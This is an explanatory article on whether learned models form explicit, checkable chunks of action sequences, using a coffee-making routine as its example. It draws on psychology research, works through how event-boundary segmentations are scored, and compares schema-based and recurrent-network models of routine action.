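# Whether learned models can form explicit, checkable chunks of action sequences

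## What is a chunk of an action sequence, and when is it explicit and checkable?

A chunk of an action sequence is a run of consecutive steps that a person or machine treats as one unit. Psychologists have used the idea since the 1950s to explain how people remember, perform and follow long sequences. It now also comes up in work on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted by training on video, text or records of actions. Completing a long routine without error does not show that a network divides the routine into parts. If it does divide the routine, someone still has to find the parts and show that they exist.

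Making a cup of filter coffee is long enough to show the difficulty.

| Step | Coarse division | Fine division |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fill the kettle at the tap | Heat the water | Fill the kettle |
| 2. Set the kettle on its base | Heat the water | Start the kettle |
| 3. Press the switch | Heat the water | Start the kettle |
| 4. Take the beans from the cupboard | Prepare the coffee | Grind the beans |
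| 5. Tip the beans into the grinder | Prepare the coffee | Grind the beans |
| 6. Run the grinder | Prepare the coffee | Grind the beans |
| 7. Set the cone on the mug | Prepare the coffee | Load the cone |
| 8. Put a filter paper in the cone | Prepare the coffee | Load the cone |
| 9. Tip the grounds into the paper | Prepare the coffee | Load the cone |
| 10. Pour the water over the grounds | Brew | Pour and drain |
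| 11. Wait for the water to drain | Brew | Pour and drain |
| 12. Lift off the cone and throw the paper away | Brew | Clear away |

Both divisions are defensible. The coarse one has three units, with breaks after steps 3 and 9. The fine one has six units, keeping those breaks and adding others after steps 1, 6 and 11. Somebody teaching a child would probably use the fine division, and somebody recounting their morning would put all twelve steps under "made coffee". Both divisions also leave out an overlap. The person's steps in "heat the water" end at the switch, but the water keeps heating while they grind the beans in the next unit.

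### From reflex chains to button presses

American behaviourists in the first half of the twentieth century explained action sequences without chunks. They described a sequence as a reflex chain, in which the sensation from each movement triggers the next movement. For example, feeling the kettle settle on its base would trigger pressing the switch. Karl Lashley, a neurophysiologist at Harvard, argued against this account in 1951. Rosenbaum, Cohen and colleagues (2007), in *The problem of serial order in behavior*, list his three main lines of evidence. People can keep moving when sensory feedback is interrupted. Some sequences run too fast for feedback from one element to trigger the next. And slips, such as tipping whole coffee beans into the filter paper, suggest that a plan for later steps already exists.

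Lashley replaced the chain with a plan that has levels. One of his arguments was that the same behaviour can have different functions in different places. In speech, for example, a single sound can be "right", "rite", "write" or "wright" depending on the sentence around it. Similarly, in the coffee routine, tipping something out of a container occurs at steps 5 and 9, but a different action should follow each time. *Parallel Models of Serial Behaviour* (1995) describes his alternative as having several responses active at once, alongside "schemata for action".

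Lashley's three observations are evidence against sensory feedback as the trigger, but they do not by themselves show that the plan has parts. Later researchers looked for evidence of parts in other measurements, including timing. Rosenbaum and colleagues report that the gap between one response and the next tends to be longer when the upcoming phrase is larger, and researchers have interpreted the extra time as the time needed to unpack a unit into its members. Rosenbaum and colleagues also respond to the common complaint that talk of plans assumes a little person inside the head who writes them. They argue that a plan can be a memory for what is to come, and need be no more mysterious than a memory for what has happened.

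The word "chunk" comes from work on memory. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller asked what limits the number of items a person can repeat back after one hearing. In the experiments he cites, people managed nine binary digits, which carry one bit each, or about five words picked at random from a list of a thousand, which carry about ten bits each. The five words carry more than five times as much information as the nine digits, so the limit is not a fixed amount of information. Miller called the items chunks and argued that learning makes them larger. A beginner at radiotelegraphy hears separate dots and dashes, then letters, and later words and whole phrases. According to Miller, the simplest way to build a larger chunk is to group some events, give the group a new name, and remember the name. His colleague Sidney Smith practiced renaming short groups of binary digits until he could repeat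 back about forty digits in a row.

Miller also conceded that psychologists were "not very definite about what constitutes a chunk". For example, five one-syllable words contain about fifteen speech sounds. It seems clear that a listener who repeats them has recalled five words rather than fifteen sounds, but counting what was recalled doesn't settle this. The number of chunks depends on what the listener treats as one unit, which an experimenter has to infer.

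Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, used pauses to find the boundaries between chunks. They showed a chess position for five seconds to a master, a strong club player and a beginner, and asked each to rebuild it. In middle-game positions the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, so his general memory was no better than the others'. Chase and Simon inferred that he saw familiar groups of pieces, and they took a pause of about two seconds or more between two placements to mark the start of a new chunk. They also separated a chunk's label from its content. They hypothesized that short-term memory holds only the label, which gives access to the members of the group in long-term memory.

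The standard way to divide watched activity into units is to have viewers of a film press a button whenever they judge that one meaningful action ends and a different one begins. Newtson introduced this technique in 1973 and describes it in *Task and Observer Skill Factors in Accuracy of Assessment of Performance* (1977), a report for the US Army. Earlier methods were clumsier. In a 1956 study, viewers described aloud what the actor did, which assumes that people can put their units into words. In a 1963 study, viewers watched a film and then sorted a numbered series of cards, one small action per card, into groups that felt like single happenings. They agreed well at some points and poorly at others. The disagreement came from the size of their units, since one viewer had sorted by goals and another by the subgoals within them.

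Newtson asked some viewers to mark the largest actions that seemed natural and meaningful, and others to mark the smallest. Those who marked small units were more confident in their judgements of the person on the film. In a second experiment, he inserted thirty seconds of unexpected behaviour into a film of a man building a molecular model, and viewers used smaller units afterwards. So the size of the units depends partly on the viewer and can change during a film.

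This freedom has limits. Hard, Recchia and Tversky (2011), in *The shape of action*, note that people could in principle press the button anywhere, yet agree remarkably well both with each other and with themselves on a second viewing. The units also fit inside one another. Zacks and Tversky (2001), in *Event structure in perception and conception*, compare events to objects: an event belongs to a kind, as a chair does, and it has parts, as a chair has legs. In an example from Gozukara, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *The Metastable Mind*, preparing breakfast contains brewing coffee, which contains boiling water, which contains filling the boiler, and so on down to moving a hand. (One influential account, event segmentation theory, puts the boundaries where a viewer's predictions fail.)

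### A boundary is a moment, a chunk has content

An event is a stretch of time that an observer perceives as one unit of activity. An event boundary is the moment when the observer judges that one event ends and the next begins. A chunk is a run of consecutive steps that a person or network treats as one unit when performing, predicting or remembering a sequence. It has a start, an end and an identity. Granularity is the length of the units, which can range from single movements to whole activities.

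A model can detect the boundaries between chunks without having learned the chunks themselves, though people often treat the two as the same. Suppose a network processes the coffee film and flags two moments, one after step 3 and one after step 9. These are the coarse boundaries, but the network may have found them only because the hand left the kettle and later came back to it. Its output doesn't show that it distinguishes preparing the coffee from brewing it, that it would treat grinding for a second cup as the same unit, or that it has learned the order of the steps inside a unit. If the person tipped the grounds into the bare cone and added the paper afterwards, a boundary detector could still flag the same two moments, whereas a system with a chunk for loading the cone should register the error.

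Much of the research on video concerns only boundaries. *Can an LVLM Perceive Event Boundaries Like a Human?* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses generic event boundary detection, the task of finding where the structure of an activity changes. The task doesn't require identifying the activity, so success at it is evidence about timing. Annotators for the task's main benchmark were told to mark boundaries roughly "one level deeper" than the event that the whole clip shows. For a clip of somebody making coffee, that would give something close to the coarse division above. Without such an instruction, two annotators could both divide the clip sensibly but seem to disagree because they chose different levels of detail.

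### Explicit, implicit, checkable

A chunk is explicit when its start, end and identity are stored in a variable that anyone can read directly. For example, a coffee machine has an explicit chunk for grinding if its program sets a variable called "stage" to "grinding" from step 4 to step 6. A chunk is implicit when people can recover it only by fitting another model to the system's behaviour or internal numbers. The chess master's chunks are implicit because Chase and Simon had to reconstruct them from recorded pauses and a two-second rule.

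A chunk is checkable when independent evidence could refute what it implies about timing or content. Cutting a record of placements at every long pause is not a test, because any record with long pauses will yield groups. Chase and Simon therefore derived predictions that could fail. If the groups are real, the chess relations between two pieces placed in quick succession, such as defence or shared colour, should differ from those between two pieces placed on either side of a pause. In a second task, players copied a position that stayed in view, glancing back at it as needed. The relations within a single glance should resemble those within a burst of recall, and a mismatch would have counted against the hypothesis.

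A chunk can be explicit or checkable without being both. Suppose a designer gives a network a slot for "current unit", and during the coffee routine it reads 14, then 3, then 14 again. Anyone can read the slot, but until somebody says what 14 stands for and when it should come back, no observation could show that it is wrong. A researcher may instead recover an implicit unit from a network's internal numbers, predict where it will start in a hundred recipes not used in the fitting, and turn out to be wrong. That unit is checkable because the prediction could fail, even though nobody can read the unit directly.

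### What researchers can measure inside a network

Most of the networks discussed here learn to predict the next step from the sequence so far, whether that step is a word, a video frame or an action. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the prediction error. It doesn't specify units such as "grind the beans", so if a network forms them, it does so because they improve its predictions.

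A network's activations are the lists of numbers it computes at each step as it processes an input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each position in the text has one vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. It is a natural place to look for information that later layers use.

Researchers have several tools for examining a network's activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one chosen property from the activations, for instance whether the grinding has begun. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each vector of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that single entries in the dictionary will correspond to things a person can name. Both tools leave the network undisturbed, whereas in an intervention the researcher changes some activations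 while the network runs and checks whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"The model has learned the parts of making coffee" can mean at least four things.

1. The model names the boundary when someone asks for it.
2. The model's activations carry the boundary.
3. A readable variable marks the unit.
4. Changing the unit changes what the model does over several steps, in the way predicted.

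A language model names the parts of a routine when it is asked where they fall and answers, for example, that a new part begins at step 4. Recipes and manuals are full of such divisions, so the model could work out the answer from the written list once asked. It need not have registered any boundary while reading the steps or while choosing them one by one for a robot. Some activations must produce the answer, so the claim about activations has to concern the ordinary run of the routine, with no question about parts in the input. Kang and colleagues gather evidence about naming when they give a video clip to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, and ask it for the times at which one coherent event gives way to another.

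Suppose a probe reads the activations during an ordinary run, with no question asked, and identifies step 4 as the start of a new part. Suppose it also does this for recipes it has not seen before. The activations then contain enough information to locate the boundary, but that information may be spread over thousands of numbers and mixed with the position in the list and the appearance of a new object. The network may have no variable that switches at step 4 and holds its value until step 9. The probe may also be supplying the boundary itself. If the activations only record that beans have appeared, the probe can learn that new objects usually go with new parts, and the boundary then exists only in the probe. A sparse autoencoder may give something easier to read, such as one dictionary entry that stays active throughout the grinding. But someone had to train the autoencoder to get that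 entry, so the chunk in the original network is still implicit by the definition above.

A readable variable may also have no effect on a network's actions. Suppose a designer builds a stage variable into a network that makes coffee, much as some designers in reinforcement learning build in reusable courses of action called options. The variable correctly changes to "grind the beans" at step 4 and to "load the cone" at step 7, but the rest of the network may still choose each action based on the previous one. A researcher can test this by overwriting the variable with "pour and drain" just before step 4. If the network still takes the beans from the cupboard as usual, the variable tracked the stages accurately without controlling the actions.

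If the unit controls behaviour, the same overwriting should make the network lift the kettle, pour, wait for the water to drain, and then go on to clear away. The prediction has to cover the whole run and where it stops. A single odd action after the change is weak evidence, since almost any large disturbance to a network's activations will alter its next output.

A claim on the list does not necessarily imply those above it. Changing a pattern that researchers can find only by fitting a model might still steer three steps in a row, even if the network has no readable variable and cannot report the unit. People often seem to be like this. Chase and Simon thought that a chess master probably could not introspect on his rapid perception of the board, even though his recall depended on it.

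### Agreement with people is a separate matter

None of the four claims requires the model's units to match the ones people see. Suppose a network learns from films of one kitchen, where the cupboard hangs over the kettle and everybody reaches for the beans as soon as they press the switch. Steps 3 and 4 might then work well as a single unit for predicting the next action, even though most viewers would put a boundary between them. If changing that unit altered both steps as predicted, the unit would be real for the network, even though it would count as an error in a comparison with human button presses.

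Newtson takes up a distinction that the psychologist Roger Barker made to address a similar problem in studying people. Barker separated the units that occur naturally in behaviour from "behavior tesserae", fragments that an investigator cuts out to suit a scientific purpose. A researcher who trains a probe on human boundaries and looks for no others risks finding tesserae.

Agreement can also be misleadingly high. People often start a new part of a task by moving to a new place or picking up a new object, so a program that only measured how much the picture changes could match a good share of the human boundaries in the coffee film. Measuring that agreement, and estimating how much to expect from chance, is a separate problem. Sun and McDougle (2025) report that knowledge of how actions are built, as well as low-level visual cues, shapes where people perceive a boundary. The informative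 films are therefore those in which visual changes and action boundaries don't coincide. For instance, the light might change halfway through the grinding, or the person might go from filling the kettle to rinsing the mug without moving from the tap.

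## How is a proposed segmentation scored?

The standard benchmark for event boundaries in video is Kinetics-GEBD, which has about 55,000 web clips, usually ten seconds long. *Generic Event Boundary Detection* (Shou, Lei and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark and its scoring rules. Most clips have annotations from five people who worked independently.

A predicted boundary counts as correct if its distance from an annotated boundary is at most a fraction *d* of the clip's length. In a ten-second clip with *d* = 0.05, the tolerance is half a second either way. Each annotated boundary can match only one prediction, so marking the same moment repeatedly doesn't improve the score. For example, if an annotator marks boundaries at 2.0, 5.0 and 8.0 seconds and a system predicts four, at most three of the predictions can be correct.

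| Prediction | Nearest annotated boundary | Distance | Match at *d* = 0.05 | Match at *d* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 s | 2.0 s | 0.3 s | yes | yes |
| 5.8 s | 5.0 s | 0.8 s | no | yes |
| 8.1 s | 8.0 s | 0.1 s | yes | yes |
| 9.4 s | 8.0 s (already matched) | 1.4 s | no | no |

Two of the four predictions match, so precision is 0.50. Two of the three annotated boundaries have a match, so recall is 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 / (0.50 + 0.67), or 0.57. At *d* = 0.10 the prediction at 5.8 seconds also matches, and F1 rises to 0.86 for the same predictions. Increasing *d* further has no effect here, because the prediction at 9.4 seconds has no annotated boundary left to match. Researchers usually report F1 at ten values of *d*, from 0.05 to 0.50, and sometimes report only the average.

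The scorer compares the prediction with each annotator's boundaries separately and keeps the highest F1 as the official score, so adding annotators can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose a second annotator marked boundaries at 2.1, 5.9 and 8.0 seconds, and a third marked only one, at 5.0. At *d* = 0.05 the prediction scores 0.57, 0.86 and 0 against the three annotators. Its official score is 0.86, while the average is 0.48.

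This rule makes sense because, as Shou and colleagues found, a clip usually has two or three sensible divisions, and a system shouldn't lose points for choosing one of them. But a high score then means only that the system agreed with some annotator, possibly a different one in each clip. In *Generic Event Boundary Detection via Denoising Diffusion*, Hwang, Gong and colleagues (2025) propose a symmetric F1 that also measures how well the predictions cover every annotator. It is the harmonic mean of each prediction's best F1 against any annotator, averaged over predictions, and each annotator's best F1 against any prediction, averaged over annotators. For the single prediction above, the two averages are 0.86 and 0.48, so the symmetric F1 is 0.61.

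### Scoring segments instead of moments

A tolerance that grows with clip length becomes very loose in long recordings. In an hour of video, *d* = 0.05 would accept a boundary three minutes off. For hour-long recordings, Kang and colleagues compare the segments between boundaries instead. They measure overlap by intersection over union, the time both segments cover divided by the time at least one covers. They pair predicted and annotated segments one to one, and count a pair as correct if its overlap exceeds a threshold.

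In the worked example, the first annotator's second segment runs from 2.0 to 5.0 seconds and the system's from 2.3 to 5.8. The two share 2.7 seconds and together cover 3.8, so their overlap is 0.71. If the clip's start and end count as edges, the annotator has four segments and the system has five. The annotator's four segments overlap with their partners by 0.87, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.65. At a threshold of 0.5, all four pairs match and F1 is 0.89. At 0.7, three match and F1 is 0.67, and at 0.9, none match and F1 is 0. So the prediction that scored 0.57 on boundaries can score from 0 to 0.89 on segments, depending on the threshold. The penalty for a timing error also depends on the segment's length. Shifting a one-second segment by half a second cuts its overlap to 0.33, but the same shift barely changes the overlap of a two-minute segment.

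Psychologists more often compare each viewer with the whole group. In *Dynamic data visualizations as events*, Pauly and Schwan (2025) asked 80 people to press a key at event boundaries in animated maps. They divided each one-minute animation into one-second bins and correlated each person's presses with the share of other viewers who pressed in each bin. This gives more weight to boundaries that more viewers marked, and researchers don't have to treat any one annotator as correct.

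The raw correlation depends on how often a person presses. *PTSD is associated with impaired event processing and memory for everyday events* points out that very few or very many presses restrict the range of correlations a person can reach. Researchers therefore rescale it:

agreement = (*r* observed − *r* minimum) / (*r* maximum − *r* minimum)

The minimum and maximum are the worst and best correlations possible with that number of presses. Suppose the shares of other viewers in six bins are 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.0, 0.8 and 0.3, and a viewer presses in the second and third. With the number of presses fixed, the correlation depends only on the sum of the shares in the chosen bins. That sum is 0.8 here, the worst two bins would give 0.1 and the best two 1.4, so agreement is 0.54. Two random presses would average 0.44, because zero is the score for the worst possible placement. Pauly and Schwan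 found agreement above chance for their maps.

### Kappa and the limits of human agreement

Kappa is scaled so that chance-level agreement scores zero. This correction is needed because two annotators who each mark a few bins of a clip will agree about most of the empty bins, even if they have no shared sense of the events. Suppose they judge 20 bins as follows.

| | B marks a boundary | B marks none | Total |
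|---|---|---|---|
| A marks a boundary | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| A marks none | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| Total | 5 | 15 | 20 |

They agree on 16 of the 20 bins, or 0.80. If each had placed five marks at random, both would mark a given bin with probability 0.25 × 0.25 and both would leave it empty with probability 0.75 × 0.75, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.625. Cohen's kappa is the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, divided by the largest possible gain over chance. Here that is (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or 0.47.

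Fleiss' kappa extends this to a larger group by counting the pairs of annotators who agree about each bin. Five annotators form ten pairs.

| Bin | Annotators who mark it | Pairs who agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 of 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 of 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 of 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 of 10 |

In bin 2, for example, three pairs of annotators agree that there is a boundary and one pair agrees that there isn't. Over all four bins, the observed agreement is 30 out of 40, or 0.75. The annotators marked a boundary 9 times out of a possible 20, so the expected agreement is 0.45² + 0.55², or 0.505, and kappa is 0.49.

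Kang and colleagues divided the Kinetics-GEBD clips into 20 bins each and measured a Fleiss' kappa of 0.294 between annotators, who mark about five boundaries per clip. At that kappa, two annotators who each mark five bins share between two and three of them on average, compared with 1.25 by chance. The fixed bins somewhat understate agreement, because two marks a tenth of a second apart can fall in different bins. Shou and colleagues used tolerances between 0.2 and 1 second and found an average F1 above 0.5 between pairs of annotators for most clips. They also removed the most ambiguous clips, those with an average below 0.3, from the benchmark.

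This makes "human-level" segmentation hard to define. There is no single human division for a system to reproduce, and a system could agree with each annotator as well as they agree with each other while still missing about half of any one person's boundaries. Comparing a system's official F1 with the agreement between annotators is also unfair, because the first uses the best match among several people and the second averages over pairs. A fairer test would put a person through the same procedure as the system. Kang and colleagues did something like this when they asked ten people and a model to accept or reject 100 proposed boundaries, and compared each person with the majority of the other nine. Kappa for the people ranged from 0.248 to 0.534, and the model's 0.394 was within that range. This supports a claim of human-level performance at judging proposed boundaries, but it doesn't test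 whether the model can find them.

### Comparing with a system that ignores the video

F1 does not correct for chance, so a system's score needs to be compared with that of a null model, a segmentation that lacks the claimed structure. The null should have as many boundaries as the system, because the number of boundaries affects F1. In the worked example, a program that ignored the video and spaced four boundaries evenly would put them at 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. Those at 2 and 8 seconds would match the first annotator's, giving an F1 of 0.57, the same as the system's. A single clip cannot distinguish the system from the null, so a claim that the system follows events would need a consistent advantage over many clips.

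Shou and colleagues created a null baseline by shuffling the outputs of a simple detector, which places boundaries where the frames before and after a moment differ most. They swapped these outputs among the clips, keeping each boundary at the same relative position, and scored both the original and shuffled boundaries. They did the same on TAPOS, a set of Olympic sports videos with boundaries between the parts of an action.

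| F1 | Kinetics-GEBD, *d* = 0.05 | Kinetics-GEBD, *d* = 0.50 | TAPOS, *d* = 0.05 | TAPOS, *d* = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 0.396 | 0.564 | 0.360 | 0.615 |
| Shuffled detector | 0.336 | 0.561 | 0.158 | 0.384 |

On Kinetics-GEBD, the detector keeps most of its score after the shuffling. At *d* = 0.50 the difference is negligible, because almost any boundary in a ten-second clip falls within the five-second tolerance. Precision is about 0.99 with or without shuffling, and F1 depends almost entirely on how many boundaries the detector marks, which is about 40 percent as many as the annotators mark. An average over all ten values of *d* mixes these uninformative scores with the useful ones. Shuffling lowers the score much more on TAPOS, perhaps partly because TAPOS has only one annotator per video, so the scorer cannot choose whichever of five annotations happens to match a misplaced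 boundary.

Swapping outputs keeps the total number of boundaries but not the number in each clip. Spacing boundaries evenly can match the number in every video, but it loses the natural variation in unit length. Kang and colleagues used even spacing on 13 hours of video with 230 human boundaries. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, their system's 228 boundaries scored 0.83 and 228 evenly spaced ones scored 0.25, a gap too large to be explained by chance.

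### Matching labels per video or across a dataset

Some systems also sort the segments into kinds. In unsupervised action segmentation, a program assigns every frame to a numbered cluster without seeing any human labels. To count the correct frames, the scorer must first match each cluster to an action, usually by choosing the one-to-one assignment that gives the highest score. Sarfraz, Murray and colleagues (2021) caution in *Temporally-Weighted Hierarchical Clustering for Unsupervised Action Segmentation* that the result is therefore a best case.

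The scorer can match clusters to actions separately for each video or once for the whole dataset. Suppose two equally long videos each show grinding for the first half and pouring for the second, and a program divides both perfectly. In the first video it puts grinding in cluster 1 and pouring in cluster 2, and in the second it does the reverse. Matching per video counts 100 percent of frames as correct, but a single matching for both videos counts only 50 percent.

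Matching per video therefore doesn't show whether the same unit recurs across videos, which is part of what makes it a chunk. *CLOT* (2025) calls per-video matching the easier setting for that reason, and *Temporally Consistent Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Action Segmentation* (2024) warns that it tends to give much more favourable results. With matching across the dataset, a low score could come from either poor cuts or inconsistent clusters. The program with perfect cuts and inconsistent clusters scores 50 percent, and a program with consistent clusters and poor cuts might score the same. *D-CLOT* (2026) reports scores from both kinds of matching, which helps to separate the two faults.

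A segmentation's score should also be compared with that of a null model. Sarfraz and colleagues cut each video into equal parts without looking at the frames. On Breakfast, a set of 1,712 cooking videos, this labelled 34.8 percent of frames correctly, just above the 34.6 percent of an earlier method trained on the videos. However, the earlier method's segments were matched to the true labels across all the videos of an activity. The equal parts were matched within each video, which is easier and may partly explain why they scored as well.

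Evaluators may also tell a program how many segments to find, usually by giving it the average number for the activity. *Deep kernel video approximation for unsupervised action segmentation* (2026) leaves a similar method out of its comparison because that method was given the true number for each video.

### When a different granularity looks like an error

A system can place every boundary sensibly and still score badly because it uses smaller units than the annotators. The fine division of the coffee routine has five breaks, including both breaks in the coarse division. Scored against the coarse division, it has a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.57. The inaccurate prediction in the worked clip and the evenly spaced null have the same F1. Precision and recall are more informative than F1 here, although a system that marked too many moments could also have high recall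 and low precision.

Frame accuracy has the same problem. When Sarfraz and colleagues gave their method the largest number of actions found in any video of an activity, instead of the average, accuracy on Breakfast fell from 62.7 to 57.8 percent. Yet 83.8 percent of frames still belonged to the most common action in their cluster. The method had split some actions in two, and one-to-one matching counts the second half as wrong. (The 83.8 percent is not a safe score either, since it would reach 100 if every frame had its own cluster.)

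Shou and colleagues tried a measure that did not penalize divisions for only refining the human one, but rejected it because good and bad predictions received similar scores. A wrong boundary could pass as part of a finer division. They instead asked annotators to aim for one level of detail. Another option is to collect human divisions at several levels, as the cooking dataset 50 Salads does with a finer set of 19 actions and a coarser set of 10.

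Comparisons between benchmarks also need care. *Training-Free Temporal Abstraction for General Video Understanding* (Casanova, Brodjian and Perona, 2026) reports that the same method gets an average F1 of 83.9 percent on Kinetics-GEBD and 44.8 percent on TAPOS, and attributes the gap to the finer boundaries in TAPOS. That is plausible, but TAPOS also has different footage and only one annotator per video, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of granularity alone.

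## Does a network need explicit chunks to carry out a routine?

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions from two computer models of making instant coffee. The model in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities* (Cooper and Shallice, 2000) has a named unit for each part of the task. *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (Botvinick and Plaut, 2004) replaces those units with a small network that learned the task from examples. The network has no unit for adding sugar or adding cream, yet it completes the task without error. When Botvinick and Plaut disturb it, it makes mistakes like those of absent-minded people.

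### A hierarchy of named units

A schema is a stored unit for a familiar stretch of behaviour. In Cooper and Shallice's model, the lowest units are single actions such as picking something up. Higher ones cover larger parts of the task, such as adding sugar, and the highest covers making coffee. Each unit has an activation, a number that measures how strongly it is competing for control. The model works roughly like this:

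1. An active schema passes activation down to the schemas that serve its goals. "Make coffee" activates "add sugar", for example, because sweetening the drink is one of its goals.
2. Units at the same level inhibit one another, so that one of them wins.
3. A gate withholds activation from a step until the steps that have to come first are complete.
4. The model suppresses an action once it has performed it, but a higher schema stays active until the model has achieved all its goals.

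These chunks are explicit, because anyone can see which schema is active and when it starts and stops. They also control behaviour. The model left actions out when Cooper and Shallice weakened the influence of higher units on lower ones, and it repeated actions when they weakened the inhibition between competing units.

Botvinick and Plaut object that Cooper and Shallice's model assumes part of what it should explain. Cooper and Shallice built the hierarchy by hand and specified no mechanism for the gate. Some earlier schema models do learn, but only if someone first marks where each sequence begins and ends. People seem to need to know the sequences to find those boundaries, so it is unclear how such learning could start.

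Another problem is that routines vary with circumstances. Botvinick and Plaut imagine a waiter with three regular customers, who take zero, one and two spoonfuls of sugar. A model with a single unit for adding sugar cannot vary the amount, while a model with a separate unit for each customer does not capture what the versions share.

### How the network carries context

Botvinick and Plaut's network has three layers. The input units describe the object in view and the object in hand, using features such as "packet" and "torn". Each of the 19 output units stands for one action, such as pouring, or looking at the spoon. Between them are 50 hidden units with no assigned meaning. Each hidden unit computes

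activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

where *s* is a weighted sum of the current inputs and of all the hidden activations from the previous step. This second contribution makes the network recurrent, and it is the only way for the network to keep information about earlier steps. The most active output unit determines the action. A simulated kitchen then updates the objects and supplies the next input.

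In one version of the coffee task, the network takes 37 steps to add coffee grounds, sugar and cream and then drink. The task has four versions, because the sugar can come from a packet or a bowl and can go in before or after the cream. Two versions of tea making include sugar but no cream. Botvinick and Plaut also trained the network on 267 single steps, each pairing one possible state of the objects with every action that would make sense in that state. These steps taught the network, for instance, that it must hold something before putting it down, but they contained no sequences.

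During training, the network produced an action at each step, and the learning rule adjusted the connections to reduce the difference between that action and the correct one. The network then received the correct next input, whatever action it had produced. In half of the runs, an extra input specified the drink, but only on the first step. After 20,000 passes through the training set, Botvinick and Plaut let the network run on its own, with each action changing the kitchen. It made no errors in 300 runs. In the 100 runs where nothing specified the drink, it made coffee 55 times and tea 45 times, always following one of the six trained sequences.

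Adding sugar is the hard case because doing it from a packet involves the same eleven inputs and actions in coffee making as in tea making, but different steps should follow. Sugar also leaves no visible trace in the cup, whereas cream lightens the liquid. The network can therefore receive the same input at the end of a stir in several situations.

| Situation | In view | In hand | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
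| Tea, sugar just stirred in | Cup of brown liquid | Spoon | Put down the spoon |
| Coffee, sugar just stirred in, no cream yet | Cup of brown liquid | Spoon | Look at the cream carton |
| Coffee, grounds just stirred in, sugar next | Cup of brown liquid | Spoon | Look at the sugar |

The previous action doesn't help either, since it was stirring in all three cases. The network succeeds because the early steps of tea and coffee making leave slightly different patterns in its hidden activations, and the recurrent connections pass the difference on from step to step. An error at the end of the sugar sequence changes connections that were active earlier, so the network can learn to preserve the difference through steps where it doesn't affect the choice of action.

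Botvinick and Plaut plotted the hidden activations at each step as a point on a plane, preserving the distances between points as well as they could. The path for adding sugar has a similar shape in coffee and tea making, but one path is slightly displaced from the other. They call this "shading", meaning that the pattern for a step is mostly shared but differs slightly with the context. They also penalized large changes in the hidden activations from one step to the next during training, which might have encouraged stable patterns, but they found equivalent results when they later removed the penalty.

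They then trained the network to make the waiter's three kinds of coffee. It made all three without error, and its hidden patterns followed similar paths for each.

### Slips under noise

To imitate distraction, Botvinick and Plaut added random noise to the hidden activations after each action. At low levels of noise, errors were most common where one part of the task ended and another began. When the network made an error, it usually performed a complete part at the wrong time or skipped it, such as adding sugar twice or not at all. Its most common error in tea making was adding cream, which belongs only to coffee making.

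People's slips have a similar pattern. In diary studies by the psychologist James Reason, slips tended to be intact sequences from another context, and people more often slipped from a rare task into a common one than the reverse. Botvinick and Plaut reproduced this frequency effect by changing how often each task appeared in training. The odds of the network adding cream to tea were 0.02 when tea was five times as common as coffee, 0.07 when they were equally common and 0.15 when coffee was five times as common.

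The network also predicts that some mistakes begin several steps before they appear. When it wrongly added sugar a second time, its hidden pattern had usually begun to drift while it was still adding cream correctly. The patterns for "sugar already added" and "sugar not yet added" are most alike in the middle of the cream sequence, so noise can most easily turn one into the other there. The mistake appears only at the end of the sequence, when the next action depends on whether sugar has been added. In 100 runs, noise in the middle of the cream sequence caused many later errors, while the same amount of noise at its end caused none.

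Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) tested this prediction by repeatedly interrupting people as they made coffee. As predicted, interruptions in the middle of a part led to more errors at the next transition than interruptions at the end of one. This is good evidence for the network's account of how context is lost, because the prediction could have failed. It is weaker evidence against schemas, since a schema model might produce the same effect if its record of earlier steps faded similarly.

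Botvinick and Plaut used stronger noise to imitate action disorganization syndrome, in which brain damage disrupts everyday sequences. The network's behaviour broke into smaller fragments as the noise increased. Omissions also made up a growing share of its errors, as they do in patients who make more errors overall. The schema model had not reproduced this relationship. It had also needed a different disturbance for each kind of error, whereas the network needed only one.

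### The objections and the reply

In *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, Cooper and Shallice (2006) compare the two models and dispute the claim that schemas and goals have no causal role in routine behaviour. They object that the network depends too much on its training sequences and adapts poorly, and they question the kinds of error it makes.

The network's behavior does depend on its training, but this is not always a fault. It explains the effect of task frequency, which people also show. The dependence is more troubling for omissions under strong noise, which rise partly because the network increasingly picks things up, puts them down or looks elsewhere. It does so because those actions were so common in the 267 single-step examples, and a different set of examples might change the pattern of omissions.

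The waiter simulation shows the problem with flexibility. People adding two spoonfuls of sugar don't normally put the spoon down and pick it up again between them. The network also skips these steps, but Botvinick and Plaut had trained it on a sequence that already left them out. Its success doesn't show that it could work out which steps were unnecessary. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* reports two experiments in which people readily adapted routines to changed circumstances. What they did next didn't depend only on how often steps had occurred together.

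Botvinick and Plaut's own results give some support to the objection about errors. At one level of strong noise, 77 percent of the network's errors were omissions, 15 percent were sequence errors, and 8 percent were other kinds, such as stirring with the coffee packet. These other kinds made up about a third of errors in one group of patients. The network can produce every kind of error on the list, but not in the same proportions as patients. The comparison is rough because the proportions change with the amount of noise in the network and the severity of the patients' impairment.

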